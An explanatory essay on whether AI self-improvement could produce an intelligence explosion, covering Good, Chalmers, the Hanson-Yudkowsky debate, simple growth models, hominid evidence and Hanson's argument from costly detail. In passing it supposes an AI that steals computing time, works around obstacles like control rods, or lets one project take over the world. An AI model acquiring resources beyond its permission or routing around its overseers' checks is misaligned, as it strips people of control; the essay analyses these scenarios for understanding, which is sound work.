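# The economics of an intelligence explosion: do costly details limit the returns to intelligence?

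## What an intelligence explosion is and how returns decide it

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Whether this can happen depends mainly on the return on investing intelligence, which a laboratory does when it uses an AI to design a better one. Progress speeds up until something stops it if each gain in intelligence produces a larger gain, but gradually stops if each gain produces a much smaller one, however intelligent the AI was at the start.

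The best-known dispute over the size of this return is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky expects the return to be large. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many specific and expensive parts, so no small project could get far ahead by finding a general secret. Growth economists have since worked out the conditions for runaway progress.

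### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

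An intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from Good's argument, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and that one may make an even smaller improvement. The argument needs a premise about the size of the improvements, which Good's famous passage does not include.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as numbered premises. The first machine to surpass its designers does so by some amount, the machine it designs surpasses it by at least as much, and so on until the series reaches something far beyond any human. This holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and judged it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because intelligence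 has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems need not be better designers, or because returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued forever, each machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but the series would level off about 21% above its starting point and there would be no explosion.

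Few academics took up Good's article, and the argument over returns developed mostly on a blog. In November 2008, on *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to keep improving its own tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied, and the two argued through the end of the year, then debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate; "foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast the matter as an open problem about returns. Hanson returned to it in several posts in 2014, the year Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. One of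 them, *Irreducible Detail* (2014), gives the shortest version of the argument from costly parts. Economists then approached the question through growth theory. Aghion and colleagues wrote an early model in 2017, and Erdil and colleagues, Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and colleagues wrote others in the 2020s. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics that many of these models share.

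### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI, or a population of AIs, can use its mental work to get more computing power, build faster computers or design better algorithms. These let it do more mental work, which it can use in the same ways again. The return is how much further improvement a given gain produces in the next round.

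Yudkowsky first shows how such a number can decide an outcome in a simpler process, the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago on December 2, 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The chain reaction dies out if k is below one, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above one.

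Each added layer of uranium raised k, because a neutron then had more atoms to hit before it escaped. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held k down. As the team drew one rod out six inches at a time, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would not settle. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

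The pile's reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, which a splitting atom releases at once, k was 0.9946, so the chain would have died out without the late ones. The late neutrons raised k to 1.0006 and set the pace of growth. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that took the team 28 minutes would have taken less than two seconds. Growth thus depended on both how much came back from each round and how long a round took. The time per round also differs among an AI's investments. Rewriting its own software might take days, while building a new chip factory takes years.

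Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate beforehand that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody understands the space of possible thinking algorithms that well. Uranium also does not counteract the control rods, whereas a capable AI that met an obstacle would look for a way around it, as firms do. Yudkowsky therefore treats the problem as one of economics rather than physics.

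With those reservations, Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", the metaphorical k is well below one. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so a given amount of work returns only its logarithm. If an AI invests a million units of work in itself, it gets back 6 units, using base-ten logarithms. If it adds those 6 to the original million and invests again, the return rises only to about 6.000003, so the process is over after one round. In this world, people might build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann and find it hardly worth the cost, because the easy discoveries have already been made and a million such machines achieve only a little more than one does.

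In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy already behaves roughly this way. People reinvest what they discover and produce, and output has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs join as additional workers, and the growth rate rises gradually. Any single AI is small beside an economy of billions of people, so most progress in AI comes from the world at large rather than from one system's work on itself. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Growth could still be fast, since Hanson had predicted that the economy might double in between a month and a year.

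In the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, an "intelligence explosion" corresponds to a k (the average number of further fissions each fission causes) far above one from prompt neutrons alone. In this scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more machines, and improves greatly before anyone has to build a chip factory. By the time these quick gains run out, it is capable enough to invent new technology, which it uses to build faster hardware. Yudkowsky thinks returns this large are plausible, largely because human brains improved so much over a short stretch of evolution and because people have never been able to use their discoveries to build better brains.

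### The growth equation

The models of recent years replace the pile with an equation. Let A stand for an AI's capability. Its rate of improvement is then

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant that sets the overall speed and is unrelated to the neutron factor. The exponent r measures the feedback. Economists would call it an elasticity, meaning that when capability rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about r percent. Doubling capability multiplies the speed by 1.4 if r is 0.5, by 2 if r is 1, and by 2.8 if r is 1.5.

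Small differences in r lead to very different histories. The table takes k = 1 and starts A at 1.

| r | Solution | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | none: A reaches infinity at t = 2 |

Doubling times explain the pattern. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes 0.83 units and each later one takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, though capability still rises without limit. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units and each later one takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so in the equation infinitely many doublings take a total of exactly 2 units.

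The reaction in a pile with a steady k above one grows exponentially, as it does in a bomb, only much more slowly. Both correspond to r = 1 in the equation. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where each round speeds up the next, needs r above 1. This means the return must hold up well enough as capability rises for the growth rate to keep increasing.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and he treats the vertical line at t = 2 as a sign that some factor missing from the model must take over before then. One such factor is a ceiling on what an AI can achieve with its hardware, training data or design. Another is the time each loop takes, which the equation sets to zero. If improvements instead arrive in steps, one per unit of time, with r still at 1.5, then A is 2 at t = 1, 4.8 at t = 2, 15 at t = 3 and 76 at t = 4. Growth is still faster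 than exponential, but A never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that it cannot unless the time per loop shrinks toward zero fast enough. Although the continuous model fails near t = 2, it may still be a good guide up to that point, and it describes a 40,000-fold rise between t = 0 and t = 1.99.

A itself poses a harder problem, because nobody agrees on the units of intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and by that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The same record of progress gives r = 0 on the Elo scale and r = 1 on the odds scale. A claim that returns to intelligence are rising or falling therefore means little without a stated measure of intelligence. Several economists'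 models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, which is easier to measure but is not the same thing as intelligence.

### Four claims that often travel together

People who argue for or against an intelligence explosion often have different claims in mind: that AI will surpass people, that AI progress will accelerate, that the acceleration will sustain itself, or that a single project will take over. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others, or no evidence at all.

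AI could surpass people without much acceleration. To argue for machines somewhat more intelligent than any human, Chalmers assumes only that the methods which produced human-level AI can be extended a little. He then adds the proportionality thesis to argue that those machines would lead to ones far more intelligent than us.

Progress could also accelerate once and then hold its new pace. If AI assistance made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but progress would follow the same curve as before, only faster. Ord warns that this alone could be dangerous, since companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to react. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human researchers and chips stop growing. In the equation, this means r is above 1 with k held fixed.

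Even that would not be enough to produce what Hanson and Yudkowsky call foom, a local explosion in which one small project quickly overtakes everyone else combined. High returns do widen a leader's lead. If two projects follow the equation with r = 1.5, one starting at 1 and the other at 0.9, then by t = 1.9 the leader is at 400 and its rival at 92, so an 11% lead has become more than a fourfold one. With r = 1 the lead would have stayed at 11%, and with r = 0.5 it would have shrunk to about 5%. But this calculation assumes that neither project learns from the other. If the rival can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy its products, both may grow explosively without drawing far apart, and the explosion would happen across the whole industry.

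Hanson's argument from detail is about this local explosion. In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson doubts foom because, if most of the value in intelligence comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful general theory that would give the first project to find it an overwhelming advantage. Hanson does not deny there that AI will surpass people or that growth will speed up. In Hanson's earlier work, an economy run by software copies of human brains doubles every few months. It is less clear whether costly detail also prevents a self-sustaining acceleration. Costly detail lowers the return on each round of investment, which makes such an acceleration less likely. But a world full of AIs might collectively gather the details faster and faster, with each project holding only a small share.

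## The case that gains in intelligence pay for further gains

Yudkowsky bases the argument for large returns mainly on human evolution, the only process so far to have turned animals of modest intelligence into a species that builds computers. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years, and the improvements do not seem to have become harder to find. Natural selection is also a poor way to design brains, so a competent designer should get returns at least as good. An AI that redesigned itself would have a further advantage, because each success would make it a better designer. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI would either stall early or improve faster and faster.

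### The evidence from human evolution

Three points in the fossil record can serve as markers: *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, then *Homo erectus*, then *Homo sapiens*. Roughly 3.2 million years separate the first from the second, and 1.8 million years separate the second from the third. If each improvement had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second step would have lasted 32 million years. The comparison assumes that the two steps were about equally large, which nobody can measure. Yudkowsky therefore relies on the evidence as a whole (skull volumes, tools, campfires, throats shaped for speech), which seems to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

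Biologists can calculate how slowly natural selection works. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises expected offspring by 3% fails to spread about 94% of the time, and otherwise takes about 768 generations. Selection also works without foresight, so it rarely produces designs that have few useful intermediate forms. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are very efficient but have evolved only a handful of times. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

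Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to find each stage of developing intelligence easier than natural selection did, although selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*, since evolution completed the second stage so much faster than the first. This argument is strongest if engineers build something like a brain. He grants that chess programs surpassed people by a method unlike the human one, which led to no other human ability. Language models also start from a very different place than *Homo erectus* did, because they learn from human writing, so the fossil intervals are a weak guide to how hard their next improvement will be.

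Brain size is a second line of evidence. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky credits most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. Size still matters to the argument because the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should then have shrunk, just as people with bright enough rooms spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Brains grew over hominid history instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox.

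The argument indicates the direction of the effect but hardly its size. It does refute the idea that each step up in intelligence requires vastly more hardware, because brain size increased only fourfold from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that selection for size as such has not been strong recently. Within our species, brain size and measured IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that.

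A more serious difficulty is that years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. As hominids came to rely more on intelligence to survive, competition among them probably depended more on it too, so selection for intelligence grew stronger. If it was ten times as strong after *Homo erectus*, those 1.8 million years contained as much selection as 18 million earlier ones, and the returns did diminish. Yudkowsky answers, using the formulas for how mutations spread, that if each new mutation had brought only a tiny benefit, hardly any would have spread and evolution would have nearly stopped.

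That rules out a collapse in returns, but not a decline. A mutation with a 0.3% reproductive advantage, a tenth of the earlier figure, would spread in about 7,700 generations, or some 190,000 years at 25 years per generation. It would succeed only 0.6% of the time, but many such mutations could have spread at once since *Homo erectus*. Reproductive success is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer, a small mental gain brings a large reproductive advantage, and Yudkowsky concedes that a machine working on a scientific problem would get no such benefit. He thinks returns on selection were probably about constant, and that stronger selection may account for the apparent acceleration.

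The steps that led to us may also look easier than they were, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky draws on a result about such selection effects, which he illustrates with many lockpickers who each try to open five hard locks in five hours. Among the lucky few who finish, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will on average have taken no longer than one that normally takes ten. Very hard steps in evolution should therefore be spread roughly evenly over the history of life, at intervals of hundreds of millions of years or more. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short for such a step, so this kind of luck probably does not hide a great obstacle between apes and humans, though it could hide one much earlier.

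### Folding the curve in

The next step in the argument is what Yudkowsky calls "folding in." He starts with a record of progress in which the designer stayed the same, then supposes that the thing being improved does the designing while the problem stays just as hard.

Suppose human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after 4.5, and chip speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not expect this. He thinks better algorithms will matter far more than faster chips, and fast thinkers may still have to wait for factories and experiments. But the example shows how changing only who does the research could turn ordinary growth into an explosion.

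He gives no equation for the same operation on intelligence, but a simple one captures it. Let C be all the design effort that has gone into a mind so far, and suppose that its intelligence A equals C^p. Under natural selection of constant strength, C grows steadily, so p = 1 means that intelligence rises in a straight line. Now let the mind supply the effort, so that dC/dt = A. A little calculus gives

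dA/dt = pA^(2 − 1/p)

This is the same growth equation, with r = 2 − 1/p. If p is 0.5, so that doubling intelligence takes four times the total effort, r is 0 and the mind improves at a constant speed. If p is 1, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is 2, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes less time than the last.

A cautious reading of the hominid fossil record is that returns on selection were constant, which puts p at about 1. An explosion in the strict sense needs p above 1, so the hominid record alone places the AI at the boundary. Growth at p = 1 is exponential, which could still be very fast because an AI's rounds of redesign may be far shorter than a human generation.

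The result also depends on what A measures. In the equation, A must measure the ability to design minds, but the fossil evidence is of skull volume. Skull volume grew gradually throughout hominid evolution, while the ability to design minds stayed at zero for millions of years (*Homo erectus* could not do any computer science) and then rose steeply.

Yudkowsky's "bottleneck or breakthrough" prediction relies on a threshold of this sort. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, can be run on its own code to produce a faster compiler, but running it again gains almost nothing. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. A mind that cannot add noticeably to what earlier designers achieved stays at its current level. Above some level, each improvement helps the mind find the next, and it improves rapidly. Yudkowsky thinks only a narrow band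 lies between these two conditions, and that a mind making slow, steady progress on its own would be moving through the band toward rapid improvement.

Yudkowsky can only loosely bound the intelligence an AI needs to build something better than itself. Natural selection has no intelligence and still produced humans, so very little is needed in principle, but by one estimate it went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms to do so. The upper bound is an AI equal to John von Neumann that runs very fast and works on many lines of research in parallel. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold lies between these bounds, well below Good's machine, which by definition surpasses every human at everything.

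The prediction applies to a mind that works without outside help. People who use AI to improve AI can gradually push a system through the range where it would stall alone, while its share of the work rises from a little to most of it. Progress could then be smooth even if the AI alone would have stalled or taken off suddenly.

### Room above the human level

Folding in would achieve little if human minds were already close to the best possible, but Yudkowsky argues that they are far from it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He calculates that a mind a million times faster should be physically possible, and it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. The brain's methods also look inefficient, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads despite having some hundred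 trillion connections between their neurons.

Chess programs show that better methods can improve performance even with less computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on a desktop computer running at 2.4 billion operations per second. With a lead of about 500 points, it would be expected to score about 95% against Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power.

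In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after the two men debated in person, Hanson replies to this part of the case. He argues that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that people's well-known reasoning errors may do little harm in ordinary choices. He says cheaper computing will let future minds be more reliable, but every competitor can buy it. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as if some general quality of the brain were at work. Hanson thinks brain chemistry, or the tendency of able people to marry each other, could explain this without any difference in how their brains are organized. He doubts that machines will surpass people through a few discoveries about architecture, the overall design that organizes a mind's parts.

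An AI would have advantages even with an ordinary design. It could run on more processors, while a person cannot enlarge their brain. Its owners could also copy a trained system at once instead of waiting through the many years of school that every new scientist needs. Yudkowsky starts from a crude estimate that all human brains together perform 10^26 operations per second, then discounts whatever does not advance AI research. Most people are not scientists, and few scientists work on AI. Those who do must sleep and do paperwork, and they learn the same things separately because they can share thoughts only by talking and writing. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could afford the computing power that remains, though he does not calculate how much that is.

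Yudkowsky uses a chess game as evidence that people combine their thinking badly. In 1999 Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. The team chose each move by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move, while four young chess stars coordinated them and a fifth master advised. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that one brain with fast internal connections can beat thousands that communicate by speech. He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts, which substantially weakens the example.

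In a later game, in 2024, Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, checkmated a team of about 70,000 after 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. The next year 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that on the fifth move 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and a sound alternative beat it by only 700 votes. The team then organized its discussion better, with the help of five coaches, and Carlsen said they never gave him another chance.

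A large crowd with expert help can play about as well as the best individual, much better than Kasparov's win suggested. That is still a small gain from combining 143,000 people. But chess may be an unusually bad task for a crowd, because everyone works on the same move. In an economy, people divide the work and learn different things, which Hanson sees as the outside world's advantage over a single project.

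Yudkowsky finds the same weakness in science. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He mostly blames bureaucracy and the limits of human communication, which a single AI could avoid. But he admits that problems may have grown harder about as fast as fields added researchers, or that discoveries may have to come one after another, so that adding researchers doesn't speed them up. Either obstacle would also limit a million copies of an AI scientist.

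### Whether humans gained only once

Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may exist because humans are far more numerous, talk, and pass on what they learn. No single brain discovered electricity and worked out all its uses. This would weaken the argument so far, which relies on the gap as evidence of what better brains can do. If the great gain came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, it happened once, and a smarter AI could not repeat it.

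Hanson holds a version of this view. He argues that culture brings only small benefits until a species can copy skills precisely enough, and very large ones after that. Language let humans copy skills more precisely, while free hands and wide travel made culture more useful to them. Hanson thinks of a mind as a collection of modules, tools that each do well on some tasks and poorly on others. Human modules differ little from those of other primates, but the differences were enough to let innovations pass from person to person. Chimpanzees could not copy humans or trade with them, so they fell behind even though their brains were not very different in design.

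Yudkowsky also argues from the dominance of a single species. If returns to intelligence had diminished strongly, he reasons, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over all the uses of poison. On Hanson's account, a threshold explains the lack of rivals equally well. Hanson adds that the first humans could not immediately support a larger population, but their ability to do so began to grow faster, as one would expect if their new advantage lay in spreading innovations.

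Yudkowsky works through several rounds of the objection. Humans may have barely crossed the threshold, since people still transmit skills slowly and with many errors, while AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. The reply is that the first bit of sharing may bring most of the gain. Suppose the group that pools the most thinking wins. A thousand people who pool 1% of their thinking have the equivalent of ten minds, and they beat a hundred million people who pool nothing. But a thousand who pool everything have the equivalent of a thousand minds, and they lose to a hundred million who pool 1%, the equivalent of a million. Yudkowsky responds by asking why printing seems to have brought gains well beyond those of speech and writing if the decisive step came so long ago.

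Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of generality, above which a mind can understand anything that any mind can. The novelist Greg Egan imagined a future in which this threshold lies at the human level and no superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. Some people try hard to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless paper and patience, they could carry out by hand every step of a program that understands it, but they still wouldn't understand it themselves.

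Yudkowsky's answer is a judgment of likelihood. He readily accepts that hominids crossed thresholds, but he is less willing to believe that such a young species is 99% of the way across them, and he is extremely skeptical that all the important ones lie behind us. Possible future thresholds include the ability to rewrite one's own code or to spread onto new hardware. Every invention is also a one-time gain, and inventions have kept coming. But he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. This weakens his case considerably, because if nobody can say how much of the human advantage came from better brains and how much from culture, nobody can infer from that advantage how large the returns on better brains are.

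Culture complicates the evidence from brain size as well. The growth of hominid brains shows that the benefits of extra brain tissue outweighed its drawbacks. The benefits could have come from better algorithms, or from a growing stock of skills to learn from others, since a good learner gains more when there is more to learn. On the second explanation, knowledge was at least as much a cause of brain growth as a result of it. An AI would not have to wait for this knowledge to build up, because people have already written much of it down.

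François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, took the cultural argument further. He wrote that intelligence resides mostly in civilization, and that a single AI could no more design a better AI than a single person could. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with the example of Go. People had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no one could have reinvented it alone and gone on to beat the masters. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. This proves that a single system can overtake everything a civilization has learned about a game with exact and known rules, in which practice requires only computing time. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and broader problems such as how to do science, but the case for returns to intelligence in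 the wider world depends on his being right about that.

### What the case assumes about detail

According to *Debating Yudkowsky*, after one or more discoveries about how to think, a lone AI would need to learn a "vast ocean of specific knowledge" faster than everyone else combined. It could start with almost none of this knowledge if its better way of learning made the knowledge easy to acquire.

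In the collected posts from his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson illustrates his doubts about this with an earlier attempt at compounding improvement. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson believes that a few more key insights would hardly have helped, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky can reply that Engelbart's tools never improved his engineers' brains, so the gains never fed back into the intelligence that produced them.

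A general method can make specific knowledge easy to acquire. MIRI illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails. If a bent coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who knows this predicts better at first, but the rule's predictions come close within a dozen flips and very close within a couple of hundred. The rule works just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Knowing the frequency in advance helps little unless the first few flips matter a great deal.

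With a thousand unrelated coins, however, the rule needs about 200,000 flips, and no cleverer rule can avoid most of them. If the coins came from a few machines, each of which bent all its coins the same way, a better learner could notice this and need only a small fraction of the flips. Yudkowsky's case holds only if most useful knowledge is like the second collection, with enough shared structure that a much better mind can work out the details or learn them from little evidence. He correctly points out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it, but the amount needed depends on the problem, and better reasoning about intelligence in general will not settle it.

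### Return curves that history could test

Yudkowsky treats his own argument as provisional. Past investments in thinking have had very different returns, and he warns against choosing a favorite example. Each doubling of the computing power behind an unchanged chess program adds about the same number of rating points, which is a steeply diminishing return. Chipmakers' research spending grew exponentially, but chip speeds grew even faster. He thinks a good theory should explain all such cases together by describing how effort turns into results in each.

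His proposal has three stages. People on each side would first write their views as explicit curves relating investment to output, and say which historical facts would prove a curve wrong. Someone would then build a common model for comparing the rival curves. The last stage would be to weigh the curves by their simplicity and fit with history, and calculate what they imply for an AI that improves itself. Even then, he expected only a handful of yes-or-no answers. He expected one to be that an explosion will happen, because he believes history already rules out most of the regular curves that would prevent it.

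*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* does not supply the curves, and Yudkowsky thought the whole project might be the size of a doctoral thesis. Its evidence counts against extreme curves, such as those on which every step in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the last. Curves near the boundary of an explosion are much harder to exclude. In the simple equation for folding in, p = 0.9 gives an r of 0.89, and each doubling of intelligence takes about 8% longer than the one before. With p = 1.1, r is 1.09 and each doubling takes about 6% less time, which is an explosion. Nobody can distinguish these two values using evidence such as fossil skulls and the remains of campfires.

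## The case that intelligence is built from many costly details

Hanson's case against a local explosion rests on what he calls irreducible detail, specific information that no short general theory can replace, so that people have to acquire it piece by piece, at a cost. His post *Irreducible Detail* is only a few hundred words long and leaves some of its steps implicit. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

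1. In many fields, the best general theories leave out details that nobody can learn cheaply, and the theories themselves explain why.
2. Intelligence resembles these fields. A mind is capable mainly because it contains many modules, none of them fully general, and because it uses many of them on each task.
3. The architecture that organizes the modules makes some difference, but usually a small one compared with having more and better modules.
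4. Software firms already compete to improve modules, and most ways of improving them or finding new ones would cost more than they would earn.
5. Most of the value in intelligence therefore comes from accumulating many expensive parts.
6. So there may well be no powerful general theory of intelligence that would give the first project to find it an overwhelming advantage.

Hanson offers the first premise as a pattern that makes the others easier to believe. The argument depends mostly on the second and third, because the pattern would hardly matter if minds turned out to be exceptions to it.

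### Five fields where detail is expensive

Thermodynamics, the physics of heat, lets an engineer predict the pressure in a liter of air very accurately, but not the positions and speeds of its roughly 10^22 molecules. The air's entropy measures this missing information, and anyone who wants to obtain it must use up at least a corresponding amount of order somewhere else, such as the energy in a battery. If thermodynamics is right, no future theory will remove this requirement.

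Finance appears similar. Economists can estimate the spread of next year's stock returns, but they can rarely tell which stocks will do best. An investor who could pick them cheaply would make a fortune until others with the same ability bid up the same shares. Hanson infers that this ability usually costs more than it earns.

A well-designed code produces messages that look random. Hanson doubts any general method could break all codes, because there are so many possible codes and so many ways to look for weaknesses in them. Codebreakers instead need to know many specific things about codes and their flaws. People use a code when they expect that breaking it would take too many resources, and Hanson thinks they are usually right.

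Hanson's other two fields are innovation and ecosystems. Economists understand how innovation contributes to growth but cannot easily foresee particular inventions, because anyone who could do so would profit by introducing them early. Ecologists can explain many broad features of a forest by its climate and natural selection. But each species has adapted to the others around it, so predicting one detail of the forest requires knowing many others.

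A reader commented on the post that some of the five fields have a constant limit on how well anyone can predict, while in others the system adapts to each new theory and becomes as unpredictable as before. When traders discover a way to forecast prices, for example, their own trades move the prices and the method stops working. The reader called the adaptive kind "red queen" systems, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

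When rivals limit the returns to intelligence, the limit depends on how capable those rivals are. Hanson argues that not many investors can predict returns well, because competition among them would remove the profit. One investor could still do so, just as one project in a local explosion could do what nobody else can. Codes are a mixed case. Adding ten bits to a secret key takes the user almost no extra effort and multiplies the work of trying every possible key by 1,024, so a much faster codebreaker gains little by this method. But a codebreaker who finds a mathematical shortcut may not need to try every key, and designers can only guard against shortcuts they have thought of.

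Species in an ecosystem adapt to one another and not to ecologists, so a new theory of forests does not stop working once ecologists start to use it. The difficulty is the amount of detail, and cheaper sensors would reduce the cost of collecting it. Of the five, only thermodynamics sets a minimum energy requirement that no amount of intelligence could lower, but an AI's designers do not need to know where every molecule is.

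All five examples also concern prediction, whereas an intelligence explosion requires improvement. Engineers built better steam engines without tracking individual steam molecules, and natural selection has improved living things for billions of years without predicting anything. An AI improving itself could likewise try a thousand changes, measure the results and keep the few that worked, without a theory predicting which ones would.

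Prediction and improvement are most closely connected in innovation, because anyone who could describe a future invention in enough detail would already have invented it. If working out that description takes a lot of work, so does the invention. But the evidence for this comes from people working with the tools they had, so while it is a good reason to expect that improving AI will require a long search, it is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could carry out that search.

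### Minds as toolboxes

Hanson's post *General Evolvable Brains* suggests how a mind could be general without a single general principle behind it. Engineers can connect the same logic gates into many circuits, and a cell can combine the same chemical pathways into many networks. The human brain may be flexible in a similar way, because it has an extra-large set of mental tools that connect in many ways. Each tool may be finely made even if the set has little overall structure.

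Hanson's account can also explain the correlation between mental test scores that Yudkowsky pointed to. Suppose a brain has 100 modules whose quality varies from person to person, independently of one another, and each task uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tasks will then share about 25 modules, and people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The scores will look as though they reflect one general ability, even though no single module is general. Correlated test scores are therefore not evidence for or against Hanson's account.

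Hanson finds it implausible that a small project could take such a lead, because it would have to improve so many modules. In 2014 he considered the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources starts with a machine that usually loses to a single person with ordinary tools, and within weeks has one that can take over the world. Hanson thought that a system which does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better innovator across that range would need much better versions of thousands of modules. This seemed to him far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. A project with a thousandth of the world's programmers would improve one module for every thousand that the others improved, unless it somehow got hundreds of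 times as much from each programmer.

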